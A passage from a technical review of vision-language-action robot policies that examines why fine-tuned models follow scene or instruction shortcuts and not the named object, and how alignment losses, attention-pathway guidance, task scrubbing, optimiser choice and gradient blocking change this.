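$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\hat z_a^{(n)},\hat z_t^{(n)})/\kappa\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{B}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(\hat z_a^{(n)},\hat z_t^{(m)})/\kappa\big)},$$

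averaged with the same expression in the opposite direction. Here sim is cosine similarity, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. The researchers trained these networks on eight tasks from each LIBERO suite and tested them on the other two. The alignment score is how often the closest match was the right one.

The score was 62.74% before fine-tuning. It dropped sharply at first, partly recovered, then declined again and never returned to its starting level. Success on ordinary LIBERO tests kept rising almost throughout. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the scenes and instructions, success rose and then fell, much as alignment did after its initial drop. Over the six fine-tuned copies, the rank correlation between alignment and LIBERO-PRO success was 0.943. With six items, this means that the two rankings differed only by a swap between neighbours:

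$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{210}=0.943.$$

If the copies were independent, rankings this similar would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the copies came from a single training run, in which any two quantities that peak at about the same time will correlate. The features came from the action positions, which in π0 belong to the action expert, so the falling score shows that the expert's features became less closely tied to the instruction. The backbone may still have been able to recognise the objects.

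Xu and colleagues also found better alignment in successful attempts than in failed ones. Causation could run in either direction, because a robot that has already made a mistake sees unfamiliar images, which may disturb its features.

### What the repairs imply about the cause

If erosion causes the failures, preventing it should help. Xu and colleagues therefore added a loss that anchors the action features to the instruction's embedding in a frozen text encoder. The encoder came from a model trained on first-person videos of people handling objects. The main terms of the new objective are

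$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda L_{\text{align}}.$$

Aligning the features with the instruction's meaning could remove details needed to control the arm. The method therefore splits the features into a shared part, to which the alignment loss applies, and a private part that can hold details of the movement. Two smaller loss terms keep the parts distinct and ensure that together they preserve the original features. The extra components exist only during training.

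| Policy and test | Ordinary fine-tuning | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| π0, LIBERO-PRO | 36.0% | 40.5% |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 36.1% | 43.8% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 43.1% | 50.3% |
| GR00T N1.6, SimplerEnv | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| π0, real robot, familiar conditions | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| π0, real robot, changed conditions | 49.5% | 71.0% |

On the real robot, success with new combinations of familiar objects and destinations rose from 30% to 60%.

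These gains show that the extra loss helps, but not that it works by preventing erosion. The clearest evidence against that explanation comes from GR00T, whose standard recipe freezes the VLM backbone and trains only the action network and the layer connecting the two. The action loss could not have eroded the backbone, yet anchoring still raised average success by 5.6 points across three training runs. In this case, anchoring must have helped the action network make better use of features that were already intact.

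Anchoring also gives the policy direct supervision about the instruction, which the action loss doesn't, and this could help whether the features are damaged or merely unused. In a test with SpatialVLA, a VLA that predicts action tokens, grouping features from the same task also improved success without an outside encoder, though by less than the full method. The large gain under familiar conditions suggests that learning improved generally, because a shortcut should be enough to succeed there.

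Kachaev and colleagues tried a similar repair on the visual side, keeping the features in OpenVLA's middle layers close to those of a frozen vision model. Success rates improved in 12 of 13 changed conditions, including a rise from 43% to 58% when object positions changed. Accuracy on the 100-category probe rose to 82.13%, higher than before fine-tuning. The repair therefore added information from the vision model as well as limiting the information lost in fine-tuning, and either effect could explain the higher success rates.

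The loss that Kachaev and colleagues used also seems to have allowed a shortcut. It compared OpenVLA's features with an outside model's through a small connecting network. Success on tests with new objects and instructions was 54% when that network was trained and 61% when it was frozen. The researchers think the trained network learned to imitate the outside model's features, so OpenVLA's own features hardly had to change.

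Keeping old features unchanged is not enough for the model to succeed. When OpenVLA's visual encoder was frozen during fine-tuning, the success rate was at most 5% in every condition. The proposed explanation is a mismatch between the frozen features and the parts of the model that continued to change.

### What probes cannot show

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two policies that also learn to predict future images. In scenes from LIBERO's Object suite, they asked for a visible object other than the usual target. The arm went for the usual target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy, and for the requested object in 0.5% to 13%. Yet linear probes could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the internal features of π0.5 and GR00T.

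The probe result suggests that the policy encodes where the object is but doesn't use that information, though it doesn't establish this. The probes read the features at the positions of the instruction's words, which include the object's name. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the name, even if the network had lost all connection between that name and the object in the picture. The result does rule out the possibility that the name disappears inside the network.

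A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information could be in another layer, at another position, or in a form that a linear classifier can't decode. A more flexible probe might find it, but might also learn to compute the answer from other features. Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that its classifier can use the features, and the layers that produce the action may use different ones.

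Jiang and colleagues also looked at how the features were organised. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's instruction features clustered by requested object. Afterwards, those in the intermediate layers clustered mostly by scene. To measure the change, they split the features into 12 components and calculated how much of the variation in each component only the scene or only the target object could explain:

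$$U_{\text{scene}}=R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{target}},\qquad U_{\text{target}}=R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{scene}}.$$

Each $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a model with the named inputs explains. In every layer that Jiang and colleagues analysed from the second onwards, all 12 components shifted from the target towards the scene. The target was still decodable but explained less of the variation. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, fine-tuning may have made the target less available to later layers without removing it. Jiang and colleagues say that none of these measurements establishes the cause of the failure.

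### A scene shortcut and an instruction shortcut

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, did intervene. They first worked out what determined where the arm went in six VLAs, using five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. In each episode they recorded where the gripper first closed, which distinguishes reaching to the wrong place from failing to grasp the object.

In one test, the requested object was swapped with another while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six models closed the gripper at the requested object's original position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. π0.5 went to the original position in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved object in 42.

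This test can't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm there, because both are associated with the same location from training. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object in it, choosing scenes where that object was not where it had been in its own training demonstrations. A policy that relies on the scene should still go to the usual target's location. A policy that uses the instruction to recall a location should go to the requested object's old location, and one that looks for the object should go to the object itself.

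| Policy | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' faster version of OpenVLA, and TurboVLA both took a scene shortcut, and SmolVLA usually did too. The three π models mostly took an instruction shortcut, in which the new instruction changed where the arm went but sent it to a remembered place.

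A policy can therefore depend heavily on its instruction but use it only to look up a stored destination or movement, not to locate objects, as in Chen and colleagues' tests with swapped objects.

This changes how to interpret the earlier results on LIBERO Goal. Lian and colleagues' policy needed its instruction there, and Xie and Alanwar's OpenVLA followed the instruction when it was changed, so both policies use the instruction to select the task. But because all ten tasks share one arrangement of objects, a policy that used each sentence to retrieve one of ten memorised movements would produce the same results. To show that a policy uses the meaning of an object's name, researchers have to move the object as well as change the instruction.

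The findings for π0.5 seem to conflict, since Jiang and colleagues found that it usually went for the scene's original target. Part of the explanation may be that the Object suite uses only two places for its targets. If the original target now stands in the requested object's old place, both shortcuts lead to the same place. Zhang and colleagues selected scenes where they lead to different places. But this can't explain the whole difference, because π0.5 in Jiang and colleagues' tests almost never went anywhere except to the original or the requested target. The two copies of the model probably also behaved differently.

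### Whether the name still points to the object

To see whether the policies could still locate the object they failed to reach, Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the object's name to the patches of the main camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine moved objects, attention from the name to the object was 6.4 times the image average. When the instruction named a different object, attention to the same patches was only 1.3 times the average. In four of the other policies, attention to the moved object stayed between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average even when the instruction named it.

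π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from the same VLM, PaliGemma, whose attention does follow a moved object. The π0.5 model still had this ability after robot pretraining, but the π0 and π0-FAST models had already lost it before anyone fine-tuned them on LIBERO. Narrow fine-tuning therefore can't be what removed it. Gradient blocking in π0.5's earlier training is one possible reason for the difference.

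π0.5 attends to the moved object when it processes the object's name, but the arm usually goes to the object's old location. The attention map alone doesn't show whether the action depends on that attention.

### Cutting one pathway at a time

Information in these models passes between positions only through attention, and the instruction can reach the action by two routes. The action positions can attend to the instruction directly, or they can attend to image positions that have attended to the instruction. Zhang and colleagues call the second route the grounding pathway. They blocked each route in turn by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, leaving the image and the instruction unchanged.

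π0.5 attempted the five tasks with swapped objects. In two of them, the moved object stood where another task's target had been, so the arm might have gone there from memory. With no cut applied, excluding those cases from the count of correct reaches lowered it to 29 of 200.

| Connection cut in π0.5 | Gripper closes on the moved object | Gripper closes at its old place | Task successes |
|---|---|---|---|
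| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(Successes can exceed correct reaches because they include the two tasks left out of that count.)

Cutting the grounding pathway eliminated the correct reaches, so π0.5 had been using its ability to find the object. Cutting the direct pathway more than doubled the correct reaches, so information from that pathway had been steering the arm away from the correct object. The link between name and object was therefore overridden in this policy. In a repeat with 250 episodes, there were 35 correct reaches with both pathways intact, none with the grounding pathway cut and 71 with the direct pathway cut.

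Cutting the direct pathway left π0.5's ordinary skills intact. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes and succeeded as often as before. This matters because cutting connections can damage a network in ways unrelated to the question.

To test whether the direct pathway carries a lookup key, Zhang and colleagues let the action positions read the instruction for a different object while the image positions read no instruction. In all 50 episodes of a scene with orange juice as the target, the gripper closed where the other object had been during training, compared with 30 episodes when the action positions read no instruction either. Reading the instruction was enough to send the arm to the place paired with it in training.

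The direct cut more than doubled correct reaches but barely changed how strongly the action positions attended to the moved object. Their attention to it was typically 1.04 times that in the uncut model, so someone looking only at attention maps would have missed the improvement.

Neither cut separates the two routes completely. The instruction positions already contain information from the image when the action positions attend to them, and the image positions may carry some of the remembered location. With both routes cut (last row of the table), no instruction could reach the action. The gripper still closed at the old place in 86 episodes, so some of the pull toward that place must have come from the scene.

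Cutting the direct pathway in π0 changed almost nothing. With the cut, the gripper closed at the old place in 198 of 200 episodes and never on the moved object. Without the cut, it closed at the old place in 197. This fits the attention measurements, which suggest that π0 no longer had a usable link from name to object that could guide the gripper once the direct pathway was cut.

In the original scenes, either pathway alone was nearly enough for π0.5. It reached the object in 249 of 250 episodes without the direct pathway and in 213 without the grounding pathway. Each object was always in its usual place in the demonstrations, so the two pathways never conflicted. As with the two redundant cues in the linear model, the intended rule could not be identified from the data, so the action loss did not favor removing the lookup.

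### Guiding the arm without retraining

Zhang and colleagues turned the cuts into a method that they call pathway-separated guidance. At each of the ten steps that turn noise into an action chunk, π0.5 predicts a direction $v$, and the method also computes the direction with each pathway cut. The differences give the contribution of each one:

$$v_g=v-v_{\text{grounding cut}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{direct cut}}.$$

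For the grounding pathway, the cut is narrower here than in the experiment and only stops the main camera's image positions from reading the nouns in the instruction. The policy then follows a corrected direction:

$$\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d=v_{\text{direct cut}}+5v_g.$$

The correction removes the direct contribution and adds five times the grounding contribution. It applies to the arm's movement but not to the gripper's opening and closing. It doesn't change the network's weights or give the policy the object's location.

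An earlier method, CAG, strengthens the effect of the whole instruction by comparing the normal prediction with one made without the instruction. If the instruction both identifies the object and cues its old location, CAG should amplify both effects.

| Success rate of π0.5 | Unmodified | With CAG | With separate guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object suite, objects moved | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
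| Three suites, objects moved | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Three suites, task changed | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| Original LIBERO | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

When the target was a can of alphabet soup, CAG reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been. Increasing the instruction's influence on a policy can therefore strengthen a shortcut.

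Both parts of the separate guidance helped. In a smaller test with moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object in 42 of 200 episodes. Removing the direct contribution raised this to 75, amplifying the grounding contribution raised it to 89, and doing both raised it to 105. The researchers had chosen the method's settings using some of the episodes in the main results. On moved-object episodes from the Object suite that shared no task or starting state with the episodes used for that choice, success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

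Because the guidance method does not change the weights, it can only use abilities the policy already has. With π0, it produced six correct reaches in 500 episodes and no successes. With π0.5, it raised correct reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 of 50, but those for the barbecue sauce stayed at zero. π0.5's attention showed no preference for the barbecue sauce when the instruction named it, so there was little for the guidance to amplify.

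The guidance also became less effective the farther objects were moved. When objects in the Goal suite were more than 30 cm from their old places, the guidance raised correct reaches from 24% to 50%. Replacing the policy's own grounding signal with a push toward the object's true position raised them to 81%. For these larger moves, π0.5's signal was often too weak or too inaccurate to redirect the arm, even without competition from the direct pathway.

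## Why do models trained on the same demonstrations differ?

π0 and π0.5 grew out of the same VLM, and researchers fine-tuned both on LIBERO, but only π0.5 could still guide the arm to an object that had moved. If the recordings and the action loss alone settled which rule a policy learns, the two models should have behaved alike. The difference has to come from somewhere else, such as the network's design, its starting weights or the optimiser.

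### Seven models, two tasks

Gerigk and colleagues compared seven VLAs on the LIBERO viewpoint experiment, in which each of two tasks has its own camera position. They trained every model on three versions of the data, with the viewpoints slightly, moderately or far apart. The models were π0, π0.5, the compact open VLA SmolVLA, and four variants of SmolVLA. One variant, SmolVLA-VLM, kept the original backbone but started its action expert from random weights instead of weights already trained on other robot data. The other three used different backbones: an older version of SmolVLA's (SmolVLA-V1), π0's PaliGemma, and Qwen2.5-VL.

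Neither the VLM's benchmark score nor the model's size reliably predicted which models would follow the viewpoint in crossed tests. SmolVLA never did, while the PaliGemma variant was the most susceptible of the SmolVLA family. The Qwen variant also followed the viewpoint often and rarely succeeded, although Qwen2.5-VL has the highest average benchmark score of the VLMs compared. π0 and π0.5, which are much larger than SmolVLA, nearly always followed the viewpoint when the cameras were far apart, but so did MiniVLA, which is also small.

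The table shows averages over three training runs for LIBERO at the widest camera separation and for RoboTwin, a simulator where the background colour was the cue.

| Model | Followed viewpoint (LIBERO) | Crossed success (LIBERO) | Followed background (RoboTwin) | Crossed success (RoboTwin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
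| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

SmolVLA's shortcut rates of zero are weak evidence that it resists shortcuts, because it rarely did the right task either. In the 90% of crossed LIBERO trials that it didn't complete, it must have either failed near the right bowl or never closed the gripper, since closing it nearer the wrong bowl would have counted as a shortcut. It did take shortcuts on the real robot, where it followed the cue in more than a quarter of crossed trials once a blue towel marked one of the tasks.

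The cleanest comparison is between SmolVLA and SmolVLA-VLM in RoboTwin. Both learned from the same 400 demonstrations, and because SmolVLA normally keeps its backbone frozen, both should have received the same image and instruction features. In all three runs, the version with a pretrained action expert never followed the background, while the version with a randomly initialized one always did. The action expert's starting weights therefore determined whether the policy took the shortcut here. But π0 and π0.5 took the shortcut despite action pretraining, so such pretraining doesn't always prevent it.

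The evidence about backbones is weaker. SmolVLA-V1 presumably also started with an untrained expert, so the fair comparison is with SmolVLA-VLM. The gap between them in LIBERO, 45% against 17%, could be due to chance, since the standard deviations were 26 and 28 points over only three runs.

Three runs can average 17% with a standard deviation of 28 points only if one run followed the viewpoint about half the time and the other two almost never did. The model and the data were the same in each run, so chance during training also affects which rule a policy learns.

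### Measuring a shortcut without moving the robot

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for a sign of shortcut use inside the network. Their measure, the action margin, compares the features in a crossed case with the features that the model produces for each training task. Suppose again that the recordings show task C from viewpoint A and task D from viewpoint B. For each pair, the researchers averaged the final-layer features at the action positions over the first images of the recordings, which gives two reference points. A crossed case $x$ might combine the instruction for D with viewpoint A. Then $c_{\text{task}}$ is the reference point for D, $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the one for C, and the margin is

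$$m(x)=\frac{\|h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\|-\|h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\|}{\|c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\|},$$

where $h(x)$ holds the features for the crossed case. The margin runs from −1, when the features match those of the instructed task, to +1, when they match those of the task that the viewpoint indicates. If the reference points are 10 units apart, and the crossed features lie 9 from the instructed task and 3 from the other, the margin is 0.6.

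Across the 21 combinations of model and camera separation, the margin correlated strongly with how often the policy followed the viewpoint (Kendall's tau of 0.83). Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair, and 0.83 means that they agree on about 91% of pairs, ignoring ties. Each model appears three times in the 21 cases, so the cases are not independent and the p-value of about one in seven million overstates the evidence. Measuring the margin requires no robot trials, and a laboratory could make the crossed cases by swapping instructions between existing recordings.

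To find out which inputs move the features towards the cue, Gerigk and colleagues used attention knockout on π0, SmolVLA-V1 and SmolVLA. In one layer at a time, they stopped the action positions from attending to one source: the image, the instruction, the robot's state or the other action positions. The effect of that source is the change in the margin,

$$\Delta m=m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{knockout}}.$$

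A positive value means the source had been pushing the features towards the cue. In all three models, attention to the image did this in the early layers. In SmolVLA, attention to the instruction in later layers then pulled the features back towards the instructed task. In the models that took shortcuts, this later effect was weak or reversed.

A policy can therefore pick up the cue without acting on it if later layers correct for it. However, the knockouts show effects on the margin, not on the arm's movement. SmolVLA had the strongest correction of the three models and still succeeded in only 10% of crossed trials.

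A related measure, language share, tracks the balance between instruction and image during training. Gerigk and colleagues held the image fixed, switched the instruction, and measured how far the features moved along the line between the two reference points. This is $S_L$. Holding the instruction fixed and switching the viewpoint gives $S_V$, and the share is

$$\frac{|S_L|}{|S_L|+|S_V|}.$$

Action pretraining raised the share at the start of fine-tuning for both SmolVLA and π0. During ordinary fine-tuning, the share rose too little or fell. Gerigk and colleagues infer that training on many tasks helps a model learn to use language. This fits Xie and Alanwar's explanation of why OpenVLA ignored the coloured squares.

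### Making the cue harder to use

If a policy takes the shortcut because the cue is easy to use, making the cue harder to use should help, even if the cue remains perfectly predictive. Task scrubbing, the training method that Gerigk and colleagues propose, does this by adding a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the average of the model's visual features. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+w\,L_{\text{task}},$$

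where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy and $w$ sets its weight. The classifier learns to lower $L_{\text{task}}$. On the way back into the visual part of the network, however, the method reverses the sign of the gradient, so the visual weights learn to raise it. SmolVLA's visual weights are normally frozen, so the researchers gave it a small trainable adapter.

The method leaves the cue in the visual features. During training, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below, as did that of a separate probe with no influence on the policy. But new probes trained on the finished model could still identify the task from the visual features. The researchers suggest that these features keep changing during training, so the policy never has time to build a reliable rule on them, while the instruction stays the same.

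| Success without → with scrubbing | LIBERO, crossed | LIBERO, ordinary | RoboTwin, crossed | RoboTwin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% | 5% → 86% | 98% → 95% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% | 0% → 83% | 90% → 89% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4% → 64% | 34% → 66% | 0% → 45% | 95% → 50% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% | not tested | not tested |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% | 0% → 62% | 94% → 85% |
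| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% | 0% → 39% | 97% → 57% |

On the real robot with both the cup colour and the towel as cues, crossed success rose from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for SmolVLA-V1, with one trained copy of each.

These results are good evidence that the demonstrations didn't make the shortcut inevitable. The recordings and the action loss were the same with and without scrubbing, and the viewpoint still matched the task every time. Adding a loss term that made the viewpoint harder to use was enough to make most of the policies use the instruction. In the SmolVLA family, ordinary success in LIBERO also rose by up to 32 points, so part of the gain may come from the adapter, which gave these models trainable visual weights they otherwise lack. A run with the adapter but no classifier would show how much the adapter contributed.

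The method has drawbacks. π0.5's success on ordinary tests fell by 21 points in LIBERO and 40 in RoboTwin, and one of its three LIBERO runs still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. The right weight $w$ ranged from 0.175 to 12 depending on the model and the task. Gerigk and colleagues chose it by looking at crossed tests, which a laboratory can't do if it doesn't know what the shortcut is. Scrubbing also requires task labels, and they tried it only on pairs of tasks. With many tasks, the objects in view may legitimately help to identify the task, and making task information unstable could disturb the features that the policy needs to find those objects.

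Gerigk and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy, which worked less well. They penalised attention from the action positions to the image, which pushed language share above 90% in every model they evaluated. The SmolVLA variants stopped taking the shortcut, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79%. A high language share is therefore weak evidence that the instruction controls the arm.

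### An optimiser that learns features in parallel

The optimiser can also change which cue a network relies on. Ordinary gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, as in the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed. Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that has since become popular for training language models, largely removes this order. It writes the gradient of a weight matrix as $G=USV^{\top}$, where $S$ holds the strength of each direction, then discards the strengths:

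$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^{\top}.$$

Every direction in the gradient then gets a step of the same size. (Muon also uses momentum and approximates the decomposition to save time.)

*To Use or not to Use Muon* works out what this does to a two-layer linear network. Both layers' weights for a pattern of strength $s$ grow at the same constant rate, so from a start near zero their product is

$$u(t)=\min(t^2,\ s).$$

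In the earlier example of two patterns with strengths 3 and 1, gradient descent had barely begun learning the weak pattern when it finished learning the strong one. With equalised steps, both grow together. The network fully learns the weak pattern at $t=1$, when it has learned only a third of the strong one, and finishes the strong one at $t=1.7$.

Whether this helps depends on which cue is the strong one. In the linear model with two redundant cues, equal steps cut the larger cue's share of the output from 90% to 75%, which helps if that cue is the shortcut. If the shortcut is the smaller cue, equal steps raise its share from 10% to 25%. (Equal steps for individual weights are closer to Adam than to Muon, so this is only a rough guide.)

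The researchers found the same reversal in a small image classifier. They added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, at a position that always matched the digit. In crossed tests, the position indicated a different digit. The network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, relied more on the digit, while the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the Muon network became the better of the two at recognising digits without the pixel. Probes could read both cues from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks encoded both cues, and the optimiser had changed how much they relied on each.

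*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that Adam resists simplicity bias better than SGD. In its theoretical example, gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one input, while a simplified Adam learns a bent boundary that uses two and makes fewer errors. Adam also did better on six standard datasets with misleading cues, including the water birds and the celebrity photographs. But in the digit experiment, Adam could do worse than SGD. The two findings are compatible if the misleading cue in the standard datasets is usually the strong one, such as a background that fills most of the picture.

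Learning everything at once may have another drawback for robots. Saxe and colleagues' shared pathway learned faster than the others because many tasks contributed to its gradient, and equalised steps remove that advantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* tests this with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, training the network on only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD found the shared solution and handled the unseen pairings, while a simplified Muon fitted the training pairings just as well but memorised them separately. π0's success with a third object filmed from both cameras may have depended on this kind of sharing.

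SGD's advantage was fragile in a transformer, the type of network that VLAs use. A small transformer trained with SGD to count in a circle with different step sizes could also use a step size it had never seen, while one trained with Muon could not. But the SGD-trained model lost this ability when the researchers added layer normalisation or the usual feed-forward layers, both standard in large models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence in Muon's favour: image and language models pretrained with it coped better with corrupted inputs and adapted better to new tasks. However, corruption makes all cues harder to read, so the corruption results don't show which cue a model follows when two readable cues disagree, as a crossed test would.

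### Noise from small batches

The analysis of Muon assumes exact gradients, but in practice an optimiser estimates each gradient from a batch of examples. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) showed that the resulting noise can restore the old order.

Muon's step in each direction depends only on the sign of the gradient there. Suppose the remaining errors in two directions are 3 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The sign is then right 61.8% of the time in the first direction and 54.0% in the second. Averaged over many steps, the first moves at 0.236 of full speed and the second at 0.080, which is almost the 3:1 ratio that gradient descent would give. Without noise, both would move at full speed. For a pattern of strength $\lambda$ of which the network has learned $\theta$, the three cases are, up to a rescaling of time:

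| Training | Growth rate of $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\theta\,(\lambda-\theta)$ |
| Muon, exact gradients | $\sqrt{\theta}\;\mathrm{sign}(\lambda-\theta)$ |
| Muon, very noisy gradients | $\sqrt{\theta}\,(\lambda-\theta)$ |

In the two-layer theory, noise makes stronger patterns grow faster but doesn't produce the long delays of gradient descent, which become more pronounced in deeper networks. In an actual matrix problem, Muon learned the patterns one after another when each batch held a single example, and in parallel when each batch held all 2,000 examples.

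Batch size can also change the final solution. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer linear model on 40 examples with 100 inputs each, only five of which mattered. They used sign descent, which Muon reduces to in this model. The model fitted the data by spreading weight over many inputs when trained on the full batch, but found the five relevant inputs when trained with a batch size of one.

The evidence from large networks is indirect. In a vision transformer, smaller batches gave weight matrices with a lower effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Neither experiment tested misleading cues. The classifier with the bright pixel trained on batches of 64 and still came to favor the pixel under Muon, so ordinary batch noise doesn't always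 restore enough of the strongest-first learning order to matter. Restoring that order isn't always desirable either, because learning the strongest pattern first favors large shortcuts.

### Muon on robot policies

There seems to be no published crossed test of robot policies that differ only in their optimiser. *Weave* (2026) reports faster early progress with Muon on a simulated robot, but that robot learned from rewards rather than by imitating recorded actions. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, training VLAs on demonstrations with AdamW (a common version of Adam), Muon, and their own variant, Pion. Pion equalises the strong directions of a gradient but suppresses the weak ones, which the team considers mostly noise in the part of the network that produces actions.

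With the same number of training steps, Muon and Pion usually did much better than AdamW. On LIBERO's Object suite, one policy reached 100% success with Pion after 1,500 steps, compared with 97.0% for Muon and 32.2% for AdamW. This result is weak evidence about shortcuts, because a policy can identify the task from the layout in that suite. A second policy, which uses flow matching, was also tested on LIBERO-Plus, where each test changes one aspect of the task.

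| Success rate | Original LIBERO | New camera position | New background | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 70.4% | 69.0% | 54.5% |
| Muon | 93.7% | 68.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Pion | 96.4% | 70.9% | 84.5% | 86.9% |

Muon's large lead over AdamW disappeared when the camera moved. From the new camera positions, the policy trained with AdamW kept 89% of its original success rate, while the one trained with Muon kept 73%. This is consistent with Muon making the policy more dependent on the viewpoint, but AdamW's policy had also learned the original tasks less well, so it had less performance to lose. The gain on reworded instructions is just as ambiguous, because the task and scene stay the same and a policy that ignores the instruction would also pass the test.

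## Should the action loss be allowed to train the pretrained backbone?

During ordinary fine-tuning, the action loss updates the whole network, so the errors of an action expert that starts with random weights also change the pretrained VLM backbone. Some developers block the expert's gradient from reaching the backbone because they think it damages what the VLM has learned. Others have found that their robots perform better when the gradient reaches the backbone.

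### What an untrained expert does to the backbone

Suppose the backbone produces one feature, $h_o$, for the position of the named object and another, $h_c$, for the position of the camera. The expert predicts a single number, $\hat A=w_oh_o+w_ch_c$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\hat A-A)^2$. The gradients that reach the features are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_o}=(\hat A-A)\,w_o,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_c}=(\hat A-A)\,w_c.$$

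How the features change therefore depends on the expert's weights. Suppose both features equal 1, the recorded action is 1, and the expert's random starting weights are $w_o=-0.5$ and $w_c=0.2$. The expert predicts −0.3, and the gradients are 0.65 for the object feature and −0.26 for the camera feature. Gradient descent then weakens the object feature and strengthens the camera feature, purely because of those starting weights. If the expert already had $w_o=1$ and $w_c=0$, it would predict the action correctly and neither feature would change.

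This interference should fade as the expert learns. But the backbone may not recover the features it lost, because the action loss doesn't reward restoring features that aren't needed to fit the demonstrations.

### Blocking the gradient

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, proposed the best-known form of gradient blocking. In π0, the expert reads the backbone through attention. The network compares a query $q_a$ from each action position with a key $k_b$ from each backbone position, and the match determines how much of the backbone's value $v_b$ the action position receives. With gradient blocking, the output at an action position is

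$$e_a=\sum_b p_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(v_b)+\sum_{a'}p_{aa'}\,v_{a'},\qquad p_{ab}\propto\exp\big(q_a\cdot\mathrm{sg}(k_b)\big).$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a number unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. The expert still receives the same information, but its errors can't change the backbone's weights.

The backbone still needs to learn about robots. Driess and colleagues therefore train it to predict the same actions as FAST tokens, the compressed form described earlier, and to answer questions about images. The total loss is

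$$L=L_{\text{tokens}}+\alpha L_{\text{FM}},$$

where $L_{\text{tokens}}$ is the cross-entropy on action tokens and text, and $L_{\text{FM}}$ is the flow-matching loss. Only the first term reaches the backbone. The action tokens and the expert's positions can't attend to each other, so neither can copy the answer. When the robot acts, it uses only the expert, which is much faster than producing tokens one by one.

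An action loss therefore still trains the backbone under this method. The tokens come from the same demonstrations, and a policy can predict them from the viewpoint just as easily. Blocking the expert's gradients protects the backbone from the expert's randomly initialized weights but doesn't remove redundant cues from the data. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their policy sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data.

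The paper's most informative comparison removed only the stop-gradient. In one task, the robot had to put a named object in a drawer in a kitchen it had never seen. Without the stop-gradient, it followed the instruction less reliably and completed less of the task. In a table-clearing task, however, the policy without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well if its training included image-text data. Those data mattered most when the instructions named new objects.

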